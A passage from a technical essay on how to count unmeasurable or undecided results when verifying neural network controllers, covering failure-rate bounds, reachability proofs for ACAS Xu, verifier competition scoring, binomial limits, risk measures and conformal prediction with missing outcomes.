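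The rule can't produce a failure rate. It returns "fail" for the full set of 1,000 landings because of the 5 known failures, and would also return "fail" if there were 500. TTCN-3 also has an "error" verdict for faults in the test system, which overrides "fail". If the drone hits the mast and the test software then crashes, the overall verdict is "error", so the engineer has to check the log to find the violation.

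Unknowns can also be lost before the monitor combines any verdicts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) combines several monitors of software agents and uses four verdicts so that uncertain evidence cannot produce a definite refusal. But it scores any statement about an object without a location as false. That is sensible for its example, because a medical record that does not exist yet cannot have left its permitted area. If an engineer applied the same rule to "the drone is within 0.5 m of the mast", a landing with a NaN position would raise no alarm. A verdict for unknowns helps only if the software uses it where the value first goes missing.

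### Limits instead of a single rate

The client may accept "970 safe, 5 failed, 25 unknown" as a result. If he wants a rate, the engineer can give him a range. She does not know $q$, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the earlier formula gives

$$(1-u)\,p_m \;\le\; p \;\le\; (1-u)\,p_m + u$$

For her landings, the range is 0.5 to 3.0 per cent. Economists and statisticians often call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them for surveys and other data with missing answers.

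Counting unmeasurable behaviours as failures gives only the upper end of the range of possible failure rates. Reporting the full range also gives the lower end, which is the cautious figure for a claim that the controller is bad enough to replace.

The width of the range is $u$. If 30 per cent of the landings were missing, the range would be too wide for almost any decision, but narrowing it would require an assumption about the missing landings.

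The engineer can state such assumptions openly and see how much each contributes. If she is willing to assume that diverged landings are at least as dangerous as measured ones, the lower limit rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 per cent. She learns more by asking what would have to be true for the controller to pass. With the margin of 0.2 m, 25 landings are known failures and 25 are unknown, and the client tolerates 3 per cent:

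$$\frac{25 + 25q}{1000} \le 0.03 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \le 0.2$$

The controller passes on this sample if at most 5 of the 25 unknown landings missed the margin. Five misses would be a failure rate about eight times that of the measured landings. She can now rerun these diverged landings with a finer time step until 20 turn out to be safe or 6 turn out to have missed the margin. The controller passes in the first case, even if the other 5 all missed, and fails in the second.

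### Six outcomes in EAST

Tian and colleagues use separate verdicts and exclusion together. EAST, the system with which they plant faults in simulated robot arms, assigns each attempted test exactly one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Treatment in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| `INFRASTRUCTURE_ERROR` | An outside fault prevented a reliable conclusion | excluded |
| `INVALID_TEST` | The records do not confirm the planned fault, or other necessary evidence is missing or invalid | excluded |
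| `VALID_NO_TRIGGER` | The planted fault took effect, but the controller never met the intended challenge | no failure |
| `VALID_NONSAFETY_FAILURE` | The controller failed at its task without breaking a safety requirement | no failure |
| `VALID_DEFENDED` | The controller met the challenge and handled it safely | no failure |
| `VALID_SAFETY_FAILURE` | The controller met the challenge and broke a safety requirement | failure |

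EAST checks for infrastructure errors first, then for missing evidence, and finally for safety violations. Suppose the simulator records a robot arm dropping an object, but the log doesn't show whether the planned delay took effect. EAST then treats the test as invalid and doesn't count the drop. Excluding the test is right for a claim about how controllers respond to delays, but for a claim about how often they behave unsafely, it discards a recorded violation.

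Tian and colleagues' main comparison was between three methods of choosing tests. EAST selects tests to cover as many combinations of task, controller and type of fault as possible, Random-Legal picks permitted faults at random, and Rule-Based applies the first suitable rule. Each method had 10 tests for each combination of six tasks and two controllers. They repeated the comparison five times, for a total of 600 tests per method.

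EAST's published failure rate is 35.3 per cent, or 182 safety failures in 515 valid tests. In 82 valid tests, the robot completed its task but broke a safety requirement, so checking only task success would have missed those violations.

The published counts also allow a calculation of the rates under other conventions. The last two columns of this table are such calculations and do not appear in the paper:

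| Method | Valid tests of 600 | Safety failures | Invalid tests excluded (published) | Invalid tests counted as safe | Invalid tests counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 35.3% | 30.3% | 44.5% |
| Random-Legal | 546 | 197 | 36.1% | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| Rule-Based | 600 | 248 | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |

EAST has the lowest failure rate of the three if invalid tests are excluded and the highest if they count as failures. The cautious figure is 44.5 per cent for a claim about the safety of the two controllers in these tests, but 30.3 per cent for a claim that EAST is good at provoking failures, because counting invalid tests as failures would reward EAST for producing them.

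The true range for EAST may be narrower because some of the 85 invalid tests may never have run. EAST's budget includes candidates that it rejected before execution. A test that never ran has no hidden outcome, so excluding it is reasonable as long as the report lists the conditions that went untested.

The 11 combinations of task, controller and fault that yielded no valid evidence in the main comparison were not a random sample of the 74. Tian and colleagues break down the results of their first three experiments by type of fault, and only the fault that overrides a command to the robot's gripper has any invalid tests. Of its 1,045 tests, 717 were valid. This fault accounts for 12 of the 74 combinations, so the 11 were probably all gripper tests.

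In an earlier experiment, all 200 tests of the gripper fault were valid, and 76 of them (38 per cent) ended in a safety failure. If the 85 invalid tests had failed at that rate, EAST's overall failure rate would have been 35.7 per cent instead of the published 35.3. Excluding the invalid tests may therefore have changed the average little, provided that the earlier tests resemble them.

Readers still learn almost nothing from the 35.3 per cent average about how the controllers respond to a wrong gripper command, and they would not suspect this gap without the separate figure of 63 combinations out of 74.

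## Worst-case verification when the verifier cannot decide

EAST's missing results came from individual tests, whereas in worst-case verification a proof can be missing. The verifier may report "safe" for some parts of the starting region and give no answer for the rest.

### Reachability analysis

Verifiers for closed loops commonly use reachability analysis, which tracks whole sets of states instead of single runs. It has four steps:

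1. Enclose the initial states in a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each quantity.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that box. Passing the ranges through the network layer by layer yields a range that contains every command the network could give.
3. Propagate the box. Combine the box with the range of commands to get a new box that contains every state the system could reach by the next control step.
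4. Check the result against the unsafe set. If it stays clear, repeat from step 2 with the new box until the time horizon.

A system could enter and leave the unsafe set between two control steps. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore compute two boxes for each step, one for the states at its end and a larger one for all the states in between.

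If no box touches the unsafe set, every run is safe. If a box does touch it, the verifier has proved nothing, because the part that touches may contain no state that a run can reach. The answer is therefore "safe" or "undecided". (The exception is a box that lies entirely inside the unsafe set. The real runs must then be there too, so the failure is certain.)

### How the enclosure outgrows the real runs

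Suppose the drone moves along a line towards or away from the mast, and $d$ is its distance from the mast in metres. Once a second, a network with two neurons commands a move $u$:

$$u = 0.5\max(0,\,1-d) \;-\; 0.5\max(0,\,d-1), \qquad d_{\text{next}} = d + u$$

Each move takes the drone halfway to a point 1 m from the mast. It starts between 0.8 and 1.2 m away and must stay at least 0.5 m away for 4 seconds.

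Over the starting box, the command lies between −0.1 and 0.1 m, and this range is exact. To find the lowest possible next distance, the verifier adds the lowest command to the lowest distance and gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 m. But a drone at 0.8 m receives the command +0.1, since only a drone at 1.2 m receives −0.1. The verifier has combined one drone's position with another's command, and it repeats this error every second.

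| Second | Real runs (m) | Enclosure (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.975 to 1.025 | 0.325 to 1.675 |

Each second, the real range halves while the enclosure grows by half. At second 3 the enclosure includes distances below 0.5 m, so the verifier returns "undecided", although every run has a robustness value of at least 0.3 m. With the engineer's epsilon margin of 0.2 m, the limit becomes 0.7 m and the enclosure crosses it a second earlier.

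A verifier that kept the formula instead of two separate ranges would derive $d_{\text{next}} = 0.5 + 0.5d$ and get the exact answer. Many tools do something similar, but in larger networks the formula changes wherever a neuron switches on or off, so they usually have to approximate it.

### Splitting the starts

The engineer can also divide the starting box and analyse the pieces separately. For starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m, the enclosure gets down to exactly 0.5 m by second 4, which just meets the requirement. For starts between 0.8 and 1.0 m, it gets down to 0.4875 m, so this half remains undecided. Dividing that half again gives two enclosures that both stay above 0.73 m. The proof therefore takes three boxes instead of one, or four with the margin.

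Splitting takes far more computation when the state has many dimensions. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) study a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from a camera image of 128 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range into ten would make 10¹²⁸ cells. They instead train a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other visual differences. The verifier has only four inputs to divide, but its guarantee covers only the images that the second network can generate.

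Splitting cannot remove every undecided cell if some starts fail, because some cells will usually contain both safe and failing starts, however small the cells are. The engineer also has to stop splitting at some depth or after some time, so a cell can remain undecided because its enclosure was too loose or the verifier ran out of time.

### Why undecided cells count as unsafe

Katz and colleagues describe a method that divides the whole state space into cells. For each cell $c$, a verifier bounds the network's commands, and these bounds determine a set of cells that the system might enter next. The method then gives each cell a value $F$, which is 1 for every unsafe cell. For all other cells,

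$$F(c) = \max_{c'} F(c')$$

where $c'$ runs through the possible next cells. A value of 0 means that the cell is safe, and a value of 1 outside the unsafe set means that the analysis is inconclusive.

This applies the failure-counting convention to a proof. If a cell has the value 0, so does every cell that can follow it, and every cell after those. Unsafe cells have the value 1, so no run that starts in a cell with the value 0 can reach an unsafe cell. The proved region may leave out some safe starting states, but it contains none that fail in the model.

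The argument no longer holds if the engineer changes an undecided cell to 0 because a few simulations from it looked fine. Cells that lead into it may then also change to 0, and she would report them as proved although their values depend on those simulations. If the verifier times out while bounding the commands in a cell, she can assume that the network might give any command there. This adds possible next cells, which can raise $F$ but never lower it.

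The drawback is that undecided results spread backwards. If a loose bound does not rule out a crash from cell B, B is undecided, and so is every cell that might lead to B, even if no real run goes that way.

### ACAS Xu

Clavière and colleagues applied reachability analysis to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it tells the aircraft to continue straight ahead or to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The original system looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB. Other researchers had trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables in about 3 MB, but nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting state.

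Clavière and colleagues modelled two aircraft at the same altitude, which reduced the number of relevant networks to five. The aircraft with the networks flies at 700 feet per second. The other flies straight ahead at 600 feet per second and first appears 8,000 feet away. A collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other.

The starting states differ in where the other aircraft appears and in its heading. Clavière and colleagues divided the positions into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, giving 198,764 cells. They kept a separate box for each possible command, which prevents some of the mismatches in the drone example. But each box can split into five every second, so after 20 seconds there could be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Whenever there were more than five boxes, they merged the closest ones with the same command. This saved time but made the enclosure looser.

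If the analysis could not prove a cell safe, they divided it into eight pieces, and divided each undecided piece into eight once more. A proved piece counts towards the total in proportion to its size. With $n_0$ whole cells, $n_1$ eighths and $n_2$ sixty-fourths proved safe, the verified coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{100}{198{,}764}\left(n_0 + \frac{n_1}{8} + \frac{n_2}{64}\right) \text{ per cent}$$

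After about 12 days on a computer with 24 processor cores, the coverage was 90.3 per cent. Clavière and colleagues describe the other 9.7 per cent as starts they could not prove safe, not as collisions. For some of these starts, the enclosure may never have touched the collision zone, because the program reports a cell as safe only if the enclosure also shows that the other aircraft has left sensor range within 20 seconds. An encounter that takes longer counts as unproved.

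Coverage was about 75 per cent when the other aircraft approached from ahead on the left or right, and between 85 and 100 per cent when it approached from other directions. Clavière and colleagues suggest that the approaches with low coverage are the most critical situations. That may be true, but coverage would also be low if the networks' advice were harder to bound there and the merged boxes grew faster.

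One proposed use for the map of proved cells is a monitor that could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in an unproved cell. This treats undecided cells as unsafe. If most of them are safe, the aircraft will switch more often than necessary, but the proof still covers every encounter left to the networks, within the limits of the model.

### A proof that does not accumulate errors

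Reachability analysis passes the error from each step on to the next. An inductive invariant avoids this. It is a set of safe states that contains every initial state and that no single step can leave. If such a set exists, the system stays safe forever, and the verifier only has to examine one step.

For the drone, the starting range of 0.8 to 1.2 m is an inductive invariant. One step takes the lower half of the range into an enclosure from 0.8 to 1.1 m and the upper half into one from 0.9 to 1.2 m, both inside the starting range. These two short calculations prove that the drone is safe for any length of time, while reachability analysis with the same two boxes could not prove it safe for 4 seconds.

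Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, compared the two approaches on nine networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional maze. Each network had two layers, with between 32 and 1,024 neurons per layer. Zhou and Tripakis proposed the same rectangle as an invariant for all nine, and they also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, for 50 steps:

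| Neurons per layer | NNV | JuliaReach | Proposed invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | undecided | safe | proved |
| 128 | safe | safe | disproved |
| 512 | undecided | undecided | proved |
| 1,024 | safe | undecided | proved |
| 32, 48, 56, 64 and 256 | safe | safe | proved |

With 512 neurons per layer, neither reachability tool could prove the system safe, although the invariant shows that it is. With 40 and with 1,024 neurons, only one of the two tools succeeded. All the undecided results in these three systems came from over-approximation.

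The network with 128 neurons shows a limitation of the invariant method. Some states in the proposed rectangle lead out of it, so the rectangle is not an invariant. The system could still be safe, because its runs may never reach those states, and both reachability tools proved it safe for 50 steps. The method also requires somebody to propose a suitable set.

Timeouts depended just as much on the method. Zhou and Tripakis first gave the entire one-step question to a general-purpose solver, which timed out after an hour for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. They then checked the network and its environment separately, splitting the rectangle where necessary, and got an answer for every network in about 3 seconds or less.

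### How competitions score unknown results

Researchers compare verifiers in annual competitions. ARCH-COMP has a category for closed-loop systems with neural networks, and Zhou and Tripakis note that its tools use reachability analysis over a limited time horizon. VNN-COMP mainly covers properties of a network alone, such as whether every input in a region gives an acceptable output.

Under the scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 if it times out, crashes or answers "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same points. Under these rules, a doubtful answer raises a tool's expected score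 only if it is more than 93.75 per cent (150/160) likely to be right.

Scoring "unknown" as zero makes sense for ranking tools, because the answer is neither right nor wrong. But an engineer who uses the results in a safety claim, to count the properties that a network satisfies, has to count each "unknown" as unproved.

The best tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It gave one wrong answer and left about 6 per cent unanswered. The median tool solved 1,776, partly because many tools skipped some groups of questions. These rates do not measure how often verifiers fail in ordinary use, since researchers choose some questions for their difficulty and set time limits to fit a budget.

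The 2026 report also describes a larger test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the tool timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, or 5 per cent, with rates for individual networks ranging from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent. For two networks trained on the same photographs, it proved that the smaller one classified 66.0 per cent of the images correctly despite small changes to the pixels, compared with 60.3 per cent for the wider one. But the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wider network would have reached 74.6 per cent and the smaller one 72.6 per cent. The proved shares are valid lower bounds, but we cannot tell from them which network is more robust.

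Several groups of questions in the 2026 competition concern control, including three from the main track. The ACAS Xu questions there ask about the networks' advice, without simulating an encounter. The "cersyve" group asks whether a neural safety certificate holds throughout a state space, and the "LSNC" group concerns the stability of systems with neural controllers. The table shows how many questions three of the tools left unsolved, calculated from the published counts:

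| Group | Questions | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| cersyve | 12 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| LSNC | 80 | 0 | 72 | 71 |

None of the three tools gave a wrong answer in these groups, so the undecided share for LSNC was either zero or about 90 per cent, depending on the tool.

### What the undecided share means

An undecided share describes the verifier, its time limit and the way the engineer divided the starts, as well as the controller. The ACAS Xu questions show this over time. According to Ladner and colleagues, researchers originally needed between seconds and days for each question, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. Better tools and computers reduced the undecided share to zero without any change to the networks. (This does not settle the closed-loop study's remaining 9.7 per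 cent, which concerns whole encounters.)

The share also says little about how many undecided cases are really failures. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then makes one quick attempt at a proof. Stronger tools answered most of the questions that SuperSimple could not, so the published counts reveal what was hidden among its unknowns:

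| Group | Left undecided by SuperSimple | Property holds | Property fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 94 of 186 | 85 | 9 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 257 of 1,080 | 257 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 49 of 60 | 3 | at least 45 |

SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where common search methods have trouble finding them. Anyone who assumed from the safeNLP results that undecided questions are usually harmless would be wrong about nearly all of SoundnessBench. An engineer who cannot rerun her undecided cells with a stronger tool therefore has no general rule for estimating how many of them fail.

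Coverage also treats every part of the starting region as equally important, although some starts may occur much more often than others. Let $w_c$ be the probability that a real start falls in cell $c$. If the model is correct and every failure starts in an undecided cell, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \sum_{c\ \text{undecided}} w_c$$

For ACAS Xu, this limit is 9.7 per cent if encounters are spread evenly over the grid. It would be about 25 per cent if they all came from ahead on the left or right and were spread evenly there. The proof is the same in both cases, but the client's risk depends on where encounters begin. If the engineer does not know where they begin, she can report which cells remain undecided and let the client compare them with the expected traffic.

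### Searching for counterexamples

The engineer can learn more about undecided cells by simulating runs from them to look for violations, a search that Clavière and colleagues leave for future work. Suppose she divides the drone's starts into 1,000 equal cells and the verifier proves 900 of them safe. She simulates 50 runs from each of the other 100 and finds a violation in 12 cells. She can then work on repairing the controller for those 12 cells. The remaining 88 are still undecided and need finer splitting or a better verifier.

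The search leaves the upper limit on the share of failing starts at 10 per cent, because she has not proved any more of the starting region safe. The lower limit is still zero, because a single failing start has no area. To raise it, she can split the 12 cells until some pieces have enclosures that lie entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment. Every run from those pieces fails. If they make up 0.4 per cent of the starting region, the true share lies between 0.4 and 10 per cent. Any pieces she proves safe while splitting lower the upper limit.

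A counterexample close to the boundary may depend on rounding. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues checked every claimed counterexample by rerunning the network in a fixed software environment. If the output broke the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it kept its points, but the result did not count against another tool that had claimed a proof. The engineer should likewise repeat each violation in the model that the verifier used. A failure in a different simulator may reflect a difference between the models rather than a failure that the verifier had not ruled out.

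If a simulation diverges, it leaves the cell undecided. The run is not a counterexample, because it does not show a real state of the model in the unsafe set, but it does not show that the cell is safe either.

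## Probabilistic verification with missing robustness values

If one cell is undecided, a worst-case proof still holds for all the others. But a probabilistic guarantee is a single statement about the whole distribution of runs, so one missing robustness value can make it worthless or change what it covers.

### The sampling theorem

Akella and colleagues base their guarantee on $r^*$, the lowest robustness value in $N$ independent runs. A new run has a robustness value of at least $r^*$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, and this statement holds with confidence $1-(1-\eta)^N$.

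The guarantee is false only if all $N$ runs missed the worst η share of landings. One run misses that share with probability at most 1 − η, so $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability at most $(1-\eta)^N$. To reach a confidence level γ, the engineer therefore needs

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1-\eta)}$$

With η at 1 per cent and γ at 95 per cent, the right-hand side is 298.07, which gives the 299 runs mentioned earlier.

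Akella and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated wheeled robots that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds without coming within 0.15 m of each other. They set η to 2.75 per cent and allowed a one-in-a-million chance of error. These settings require 496 runs, and they simulated 500. With three robots, the lowest robustness value, $r^*$, was 0.0103. In 20,000 further runs, 0.13 per cent scored lower. They repeated the procedure 50 times, and the share of runs below $r^*$ never exceeded 1.14 per cent. With six robots and the same 500 runs, the share never exceeded 1.46 per cent.

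In at least one of the three-robot repeats, $r^*$ was −2.26. The guarantee was still true, since at least 97.25 per cent of runs scored −2.26 or more. But a run that scores −1 also meets that limit while breaking the requirement, so one very bad run is enough to make the theorem useless for a safety claim.

### One missing value among 299

Suppose the engineer simulates 299 landings. The drone keeps its distance from the mast in 298 of them, and one diverges.

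If she gives the diverged landing the worst possible score, −0.5 m, then $r^*$ is also −0.5 m. She can then state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of landings score −0.5 m or more, but this doesn't rule out crashes, because every crash also scores at least −0.5 m.

If she excludes it, she has 298 landings and a confidence level of 94.996 per cent, which one more measured landing would raise above 95. More importantly, the 99 per cent guarantee then applies only to landings that the simulator can measure, because her 298 values are drawn only from those. If a share $u$ of all landings is unmeasurable, she can claim only that at least $(1-u)(1-\eta)$ of all landings are safe, which is 97 per cent when $u$ is 2 per cent. She cannot estimate $u$ from the 298 values, because she excluded the unmeasurable run.

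### Limits that allow some failures

A binomial limit uses the number of failures instead of the lowest value, so one failure does not ruin it. The standard version is the Clopper-Pearson limit. If $x$ of $N$ runs failed, the 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate $p$ at which $x$ or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k} = 0.05$$

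For $x = 0$ this becomes $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, which is the sampling theorem again. For one failure in 299 landings, the limit is 1.58 per cent, so counting the diverged landing as a failure raises it by about 0.6 percentage points. To claim 99 per cent and still allow for one failure, the engineer should have planned 473 landings.

For her batch of 1,000, without the epsilon margin, the two conventions give:

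| Counted as failures | Rate in the sample | 95 per cent upper limit | Landings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 1,000 | 3.00 per cent | 4.05 per cent | all |
| 5 of 975 | 0.51 per cent | 1.08 per cent | measurable ones only |

The controller just met the client's limit of 3 per cent in the sample, but with an upper limit of 4.05 per cent, the engineer cannot claim the same for future landings. To make that claim, she could count at most 20 failures in 1,000, so she would have to show that at least 10 of the 25 unmeasured landings were safe. The limit of 1.08 per cent is well below 3 per cent, but the client would also need to know that the unmeasurable share could be as high as 3.47 per cent.

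Missing values matter more as the tolerated failure rate falls. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that was trained to stand without falling and failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Supporting a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes about 330,000 episodes without a failure, more than the 300,000 used for training. If the solver diverged once in 10,000 episodes and every divergence counted as a failure, no number of episodes could support a failure rate of one in 110,000.

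Uesato and colleagues find failures faster by training a second network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the controller. They test mostly those conditions and weight each result by how common its starting condition really is. An engineer who tests this way must also weight the runs that have no robustness value. If half of her test runs diverge, but their starting conditions are a thousand times rarer in the real distribution than in her test, the unmeasurable share is 0.05 per cent rather than 50 per cent.

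### Which statistics survive minus infinity

Many clients want to know how close the drone comes to the mast, not only how often it fails. Suppose the engineer scores each missing value as −∞, as she must when a requirement has no natural worst value. Her 1,000 values, sorted from lowest to highest, begin with 25 entries of −∞, followed by the 5 failures and the 20 landings that missed the margin.

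| Statistic | Values it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent quantile | 10th lowest | −∞ |
| 5 per cent quantile | 50th lowest | between 0 and 0.2 m |
| Mean of the lowest 5 per cent | 50 lowest | −∞ |
| Mean | all 1,000 | −∞ |

If unmeasured runs are assigned a robustness of −∞, a quantile is still finite as long as the share of unmeasured runs is below the quantile's level. It is also conservative, because replacing −∞ with the true value cannot lower it. If a landing broke off early, the analyst can use the lower end of its robustness interval instead of −∞, and the quantile remains conservative for the same reason.

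The 50th lowest value describes only the sample. For a limit on future landings with 95 per cent confidence, the binomial formula gives the 39th lowest value. That value also comes from a measured landing that met the requirement. This supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of all landings will meet the requirement, including any that the simulator cannot measure.

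Risk analysts use the same two kinds of statistic under other names, treating −ρ as a loss. The value-at-risk at level 0.95 is the smallest loss that at least 95 per cent of runs do not exceed, which is the 5 per cent quantile of ρ with its sign reversed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of runs. It is infinite if any positive share of runs has infinite loss.

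A known worst value makes the average finite again, but not necessarily informative. Suppose the 5 failures average −0.1 m and the 20 narrow passes average 0.1 m. If the 25 missing landings are set to −0.5 m, the lowest 50 values average −0.22 m. If all 25 had met the margin, the average would be at least 0.13 m, so whether it is positive or negative depends entirely on the missing values.

### Risk limits for neural controllers

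Cleaveland and colleagues computed both risk measures for six neural networks that steer the small racing car around a corner. They simulated each network 50,000 times under three models of the lidar. One adds small random errors, one removes 5 of the 21 distance readings for the whole run, and one uses a network trained on real recordings to generate the readings. (A lost reading is a missing input. The car still drives, and the run still has a robustness value.)

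With small random errors, every network had a negative limit on both measures, so at least nine runs in ten were safe. With lost or generated readings, every limit was positive. Three of the networks show how the measures can disagree:

| Network | Value-at-risk, lost readings | Conditional value-at-risk, lost readings | Value-at-risk, generated readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
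| 5 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

Network 4 had the best value-at-risk of the six networks when readings were lost. But its worst tenth of runs was worse than that of networks 5 and 6, and it ranked below both when the readings came from the trained model. Value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the worst runs are, which is why it can be used with missing values and also why network 4 ranked first.

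The amount of missing data that a limit tolerates depends on its formula too. For a value-at-risk at level β with confidence 1 − δ, Cleaveland and colleagues take the sample's value-at-risk at a higher level, $\beta + c_N$, where

$$c_N = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{\pi^2 N^2}{3\delta}}$$

At 50,000 runs, $c_N$ is 0.016. For β = 0.9, the formula therefore uses level 0.916, and the limit stays finite with up to about 8.4 per cent of the values missing. At 1,000 runs, the level is 0.995 and the limit is the sixth-lowest robustness value with its sign reversed, so the engineer's 25 missing landings would make it infinite. For the same claim, the binomial method uses the 85th-lowest value, so its limit stays finite.

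Cleaveland and colleagues ran 300 simulations of each of four controllers for an underwater vehicle in a detailed physics engine. At 300 runs, the level exceeds 1, so the formula gives no finite upper limit even with complete data. The finite values-at-risk they report may therefore be plain estimates rather than upper limits.

Their bound on the conditional value-at-risk requires a known worst cost. In effect, it adds a share of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ of runs at that cost. With $N = 1{,}000$ runs and 95 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this share is 3.9 per cent, so the bound is pessimistic even when no values are missing.

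### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the error of a prediction without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Lindemann and colleagues use it to judge a flight still in progress. A trained predictor estimates the rest of the flight, and a script computes ρ from the result. The score of a finished flight is its predicted ρ minus its true ρ, so a high score means the prediction was too optimistic.

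The engineer collects scores from $k$ calibration flights, which played no part in training the predictor, and sorts them from lowest to highest. She then takes the score at position

$$\lceil (k+1)(1-\eta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the position is beyond the end of the list, the limit is +∞. A new flight's score is equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ places in the order, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − η. Subtracting the limit from a new prediction gives a lower limit on ρ.

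If a calibration flight has no true ρ, its score could be arbitrarily high, so the conservative choice is to set it to +∞. With 1,000 calibration flights and 25 missing values, the 975 finite scores come first in ascending order. The lower limit on ρ is finite for η = 5 per cent, which uses the 951st score, but is −∞ for η = 1 per cent, which uses the 991st. Excluding the 25 flights would give a finite limit in both cases, but it would apply only to flights that the simulator can measure.

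An infinite limit can also result from too little data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) predicts whether hospital patients will die, and calibrates separately for groups of patients with different missing measurements. A group with no calibration patients gets an infinite limit, so the prediction for its members is "death or survival", which amounts to "unknown". The engineer would also get an infinite limit if she calibrated separately for gusty landings and had only 12 of them, because at η = 5 per cent she would need the 13th score.

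The conformal guarantee is weaker than the sampling theorem in one respect, because it is an average over all possible calibration sets and the failure rate for a particular set may be higher than η. After 299 landings, the average chance that the next one scores below all of them is at most 1 in 300. The sampling theorem gives a looser bound of 1 in 100, but that bound holds for 95 per cent of samples.

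### Recent work on missing outcomes

The effect of missing data on conformal prediction depends on whether inputs or outcomes are missing. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves that the average guarantee remains valid when inputs are missing, regardless of why they are missing or how the analyst fills them in. Missing outcomes are harder to handle because they remove calibration scores.

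One approach gives more weight to the observed scores that resemble the missing ones. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) does this under the assumption that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing may depend on recorded information, such as the weather, but not on the outcome itself once that information is known. The gusty landings met this condition when the gust model crashed regardless of what the drone did. The condition fails when the simulator diverges because the drone has hit the mast, and reweighting cannot represent crashes that never appear among the observed scores.

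Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee may be weaker. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) makes the same assumption and aims for validity only as the number of runs grows without limit. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026), which predicts missing links in networks, also gives only this weaker guarantee when the point to be predicted is missing. An engineer with data from 1,000 landings could not quote such a result as an exact 95 per cent guarantee.

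*Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with outcomes that have several parts, some of which are missing because of faults such as a broken sensor. Its method requires only that values go missing in the same way in new cases as in calibration. This assumption is reasonable if the same simulator produces both the calibration and the new cases, but it fails if the client's drone keeps flying in the conditions that made the simulator diverge.

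For a safety claim, weighting is useful when the engineer can show why the values are missing. Otherwise, the engineer can use a score of +∞, which is cruder but requires no assumption about the cause.

### What the confidence level assumes

All these limits require independent runs from one fixed distribution, though conformal prediction needs only the slightly weaker condition that the order of the runs carries no information. If the engineer's 1,000 landings reuse ten wind recordings, a dangerous gust missing from all ten is missing from every landing, and her effective sample size is closer to ten than to 1,000. If she shortens the time step after landing 400, she has samples from two simulators and should repeat the first 400 with the shorter step.

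She must also choose her rule for missing values before she sees the results. Suppose 1 per cent of landings hit the mast, and the simulator diverges in half of those. If she counts missing values as failures and approves the controller only after 299 landings without a failure, she will wrongly approve it about 5 per cent of the time. But suppose that when she sees a landing diverge, she blames the simulator and leaves that landing out. Then she counts only the measured crashes, which make up 0.5 per cent of landings, and she wrongly approves the controller 22 per cent of the time while still reporting 95 per cent confidence.

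If she had announced the exclusion beforehand, she would have had to limit her claim to measurable landings, though the 22 per cent would have stayed the same.

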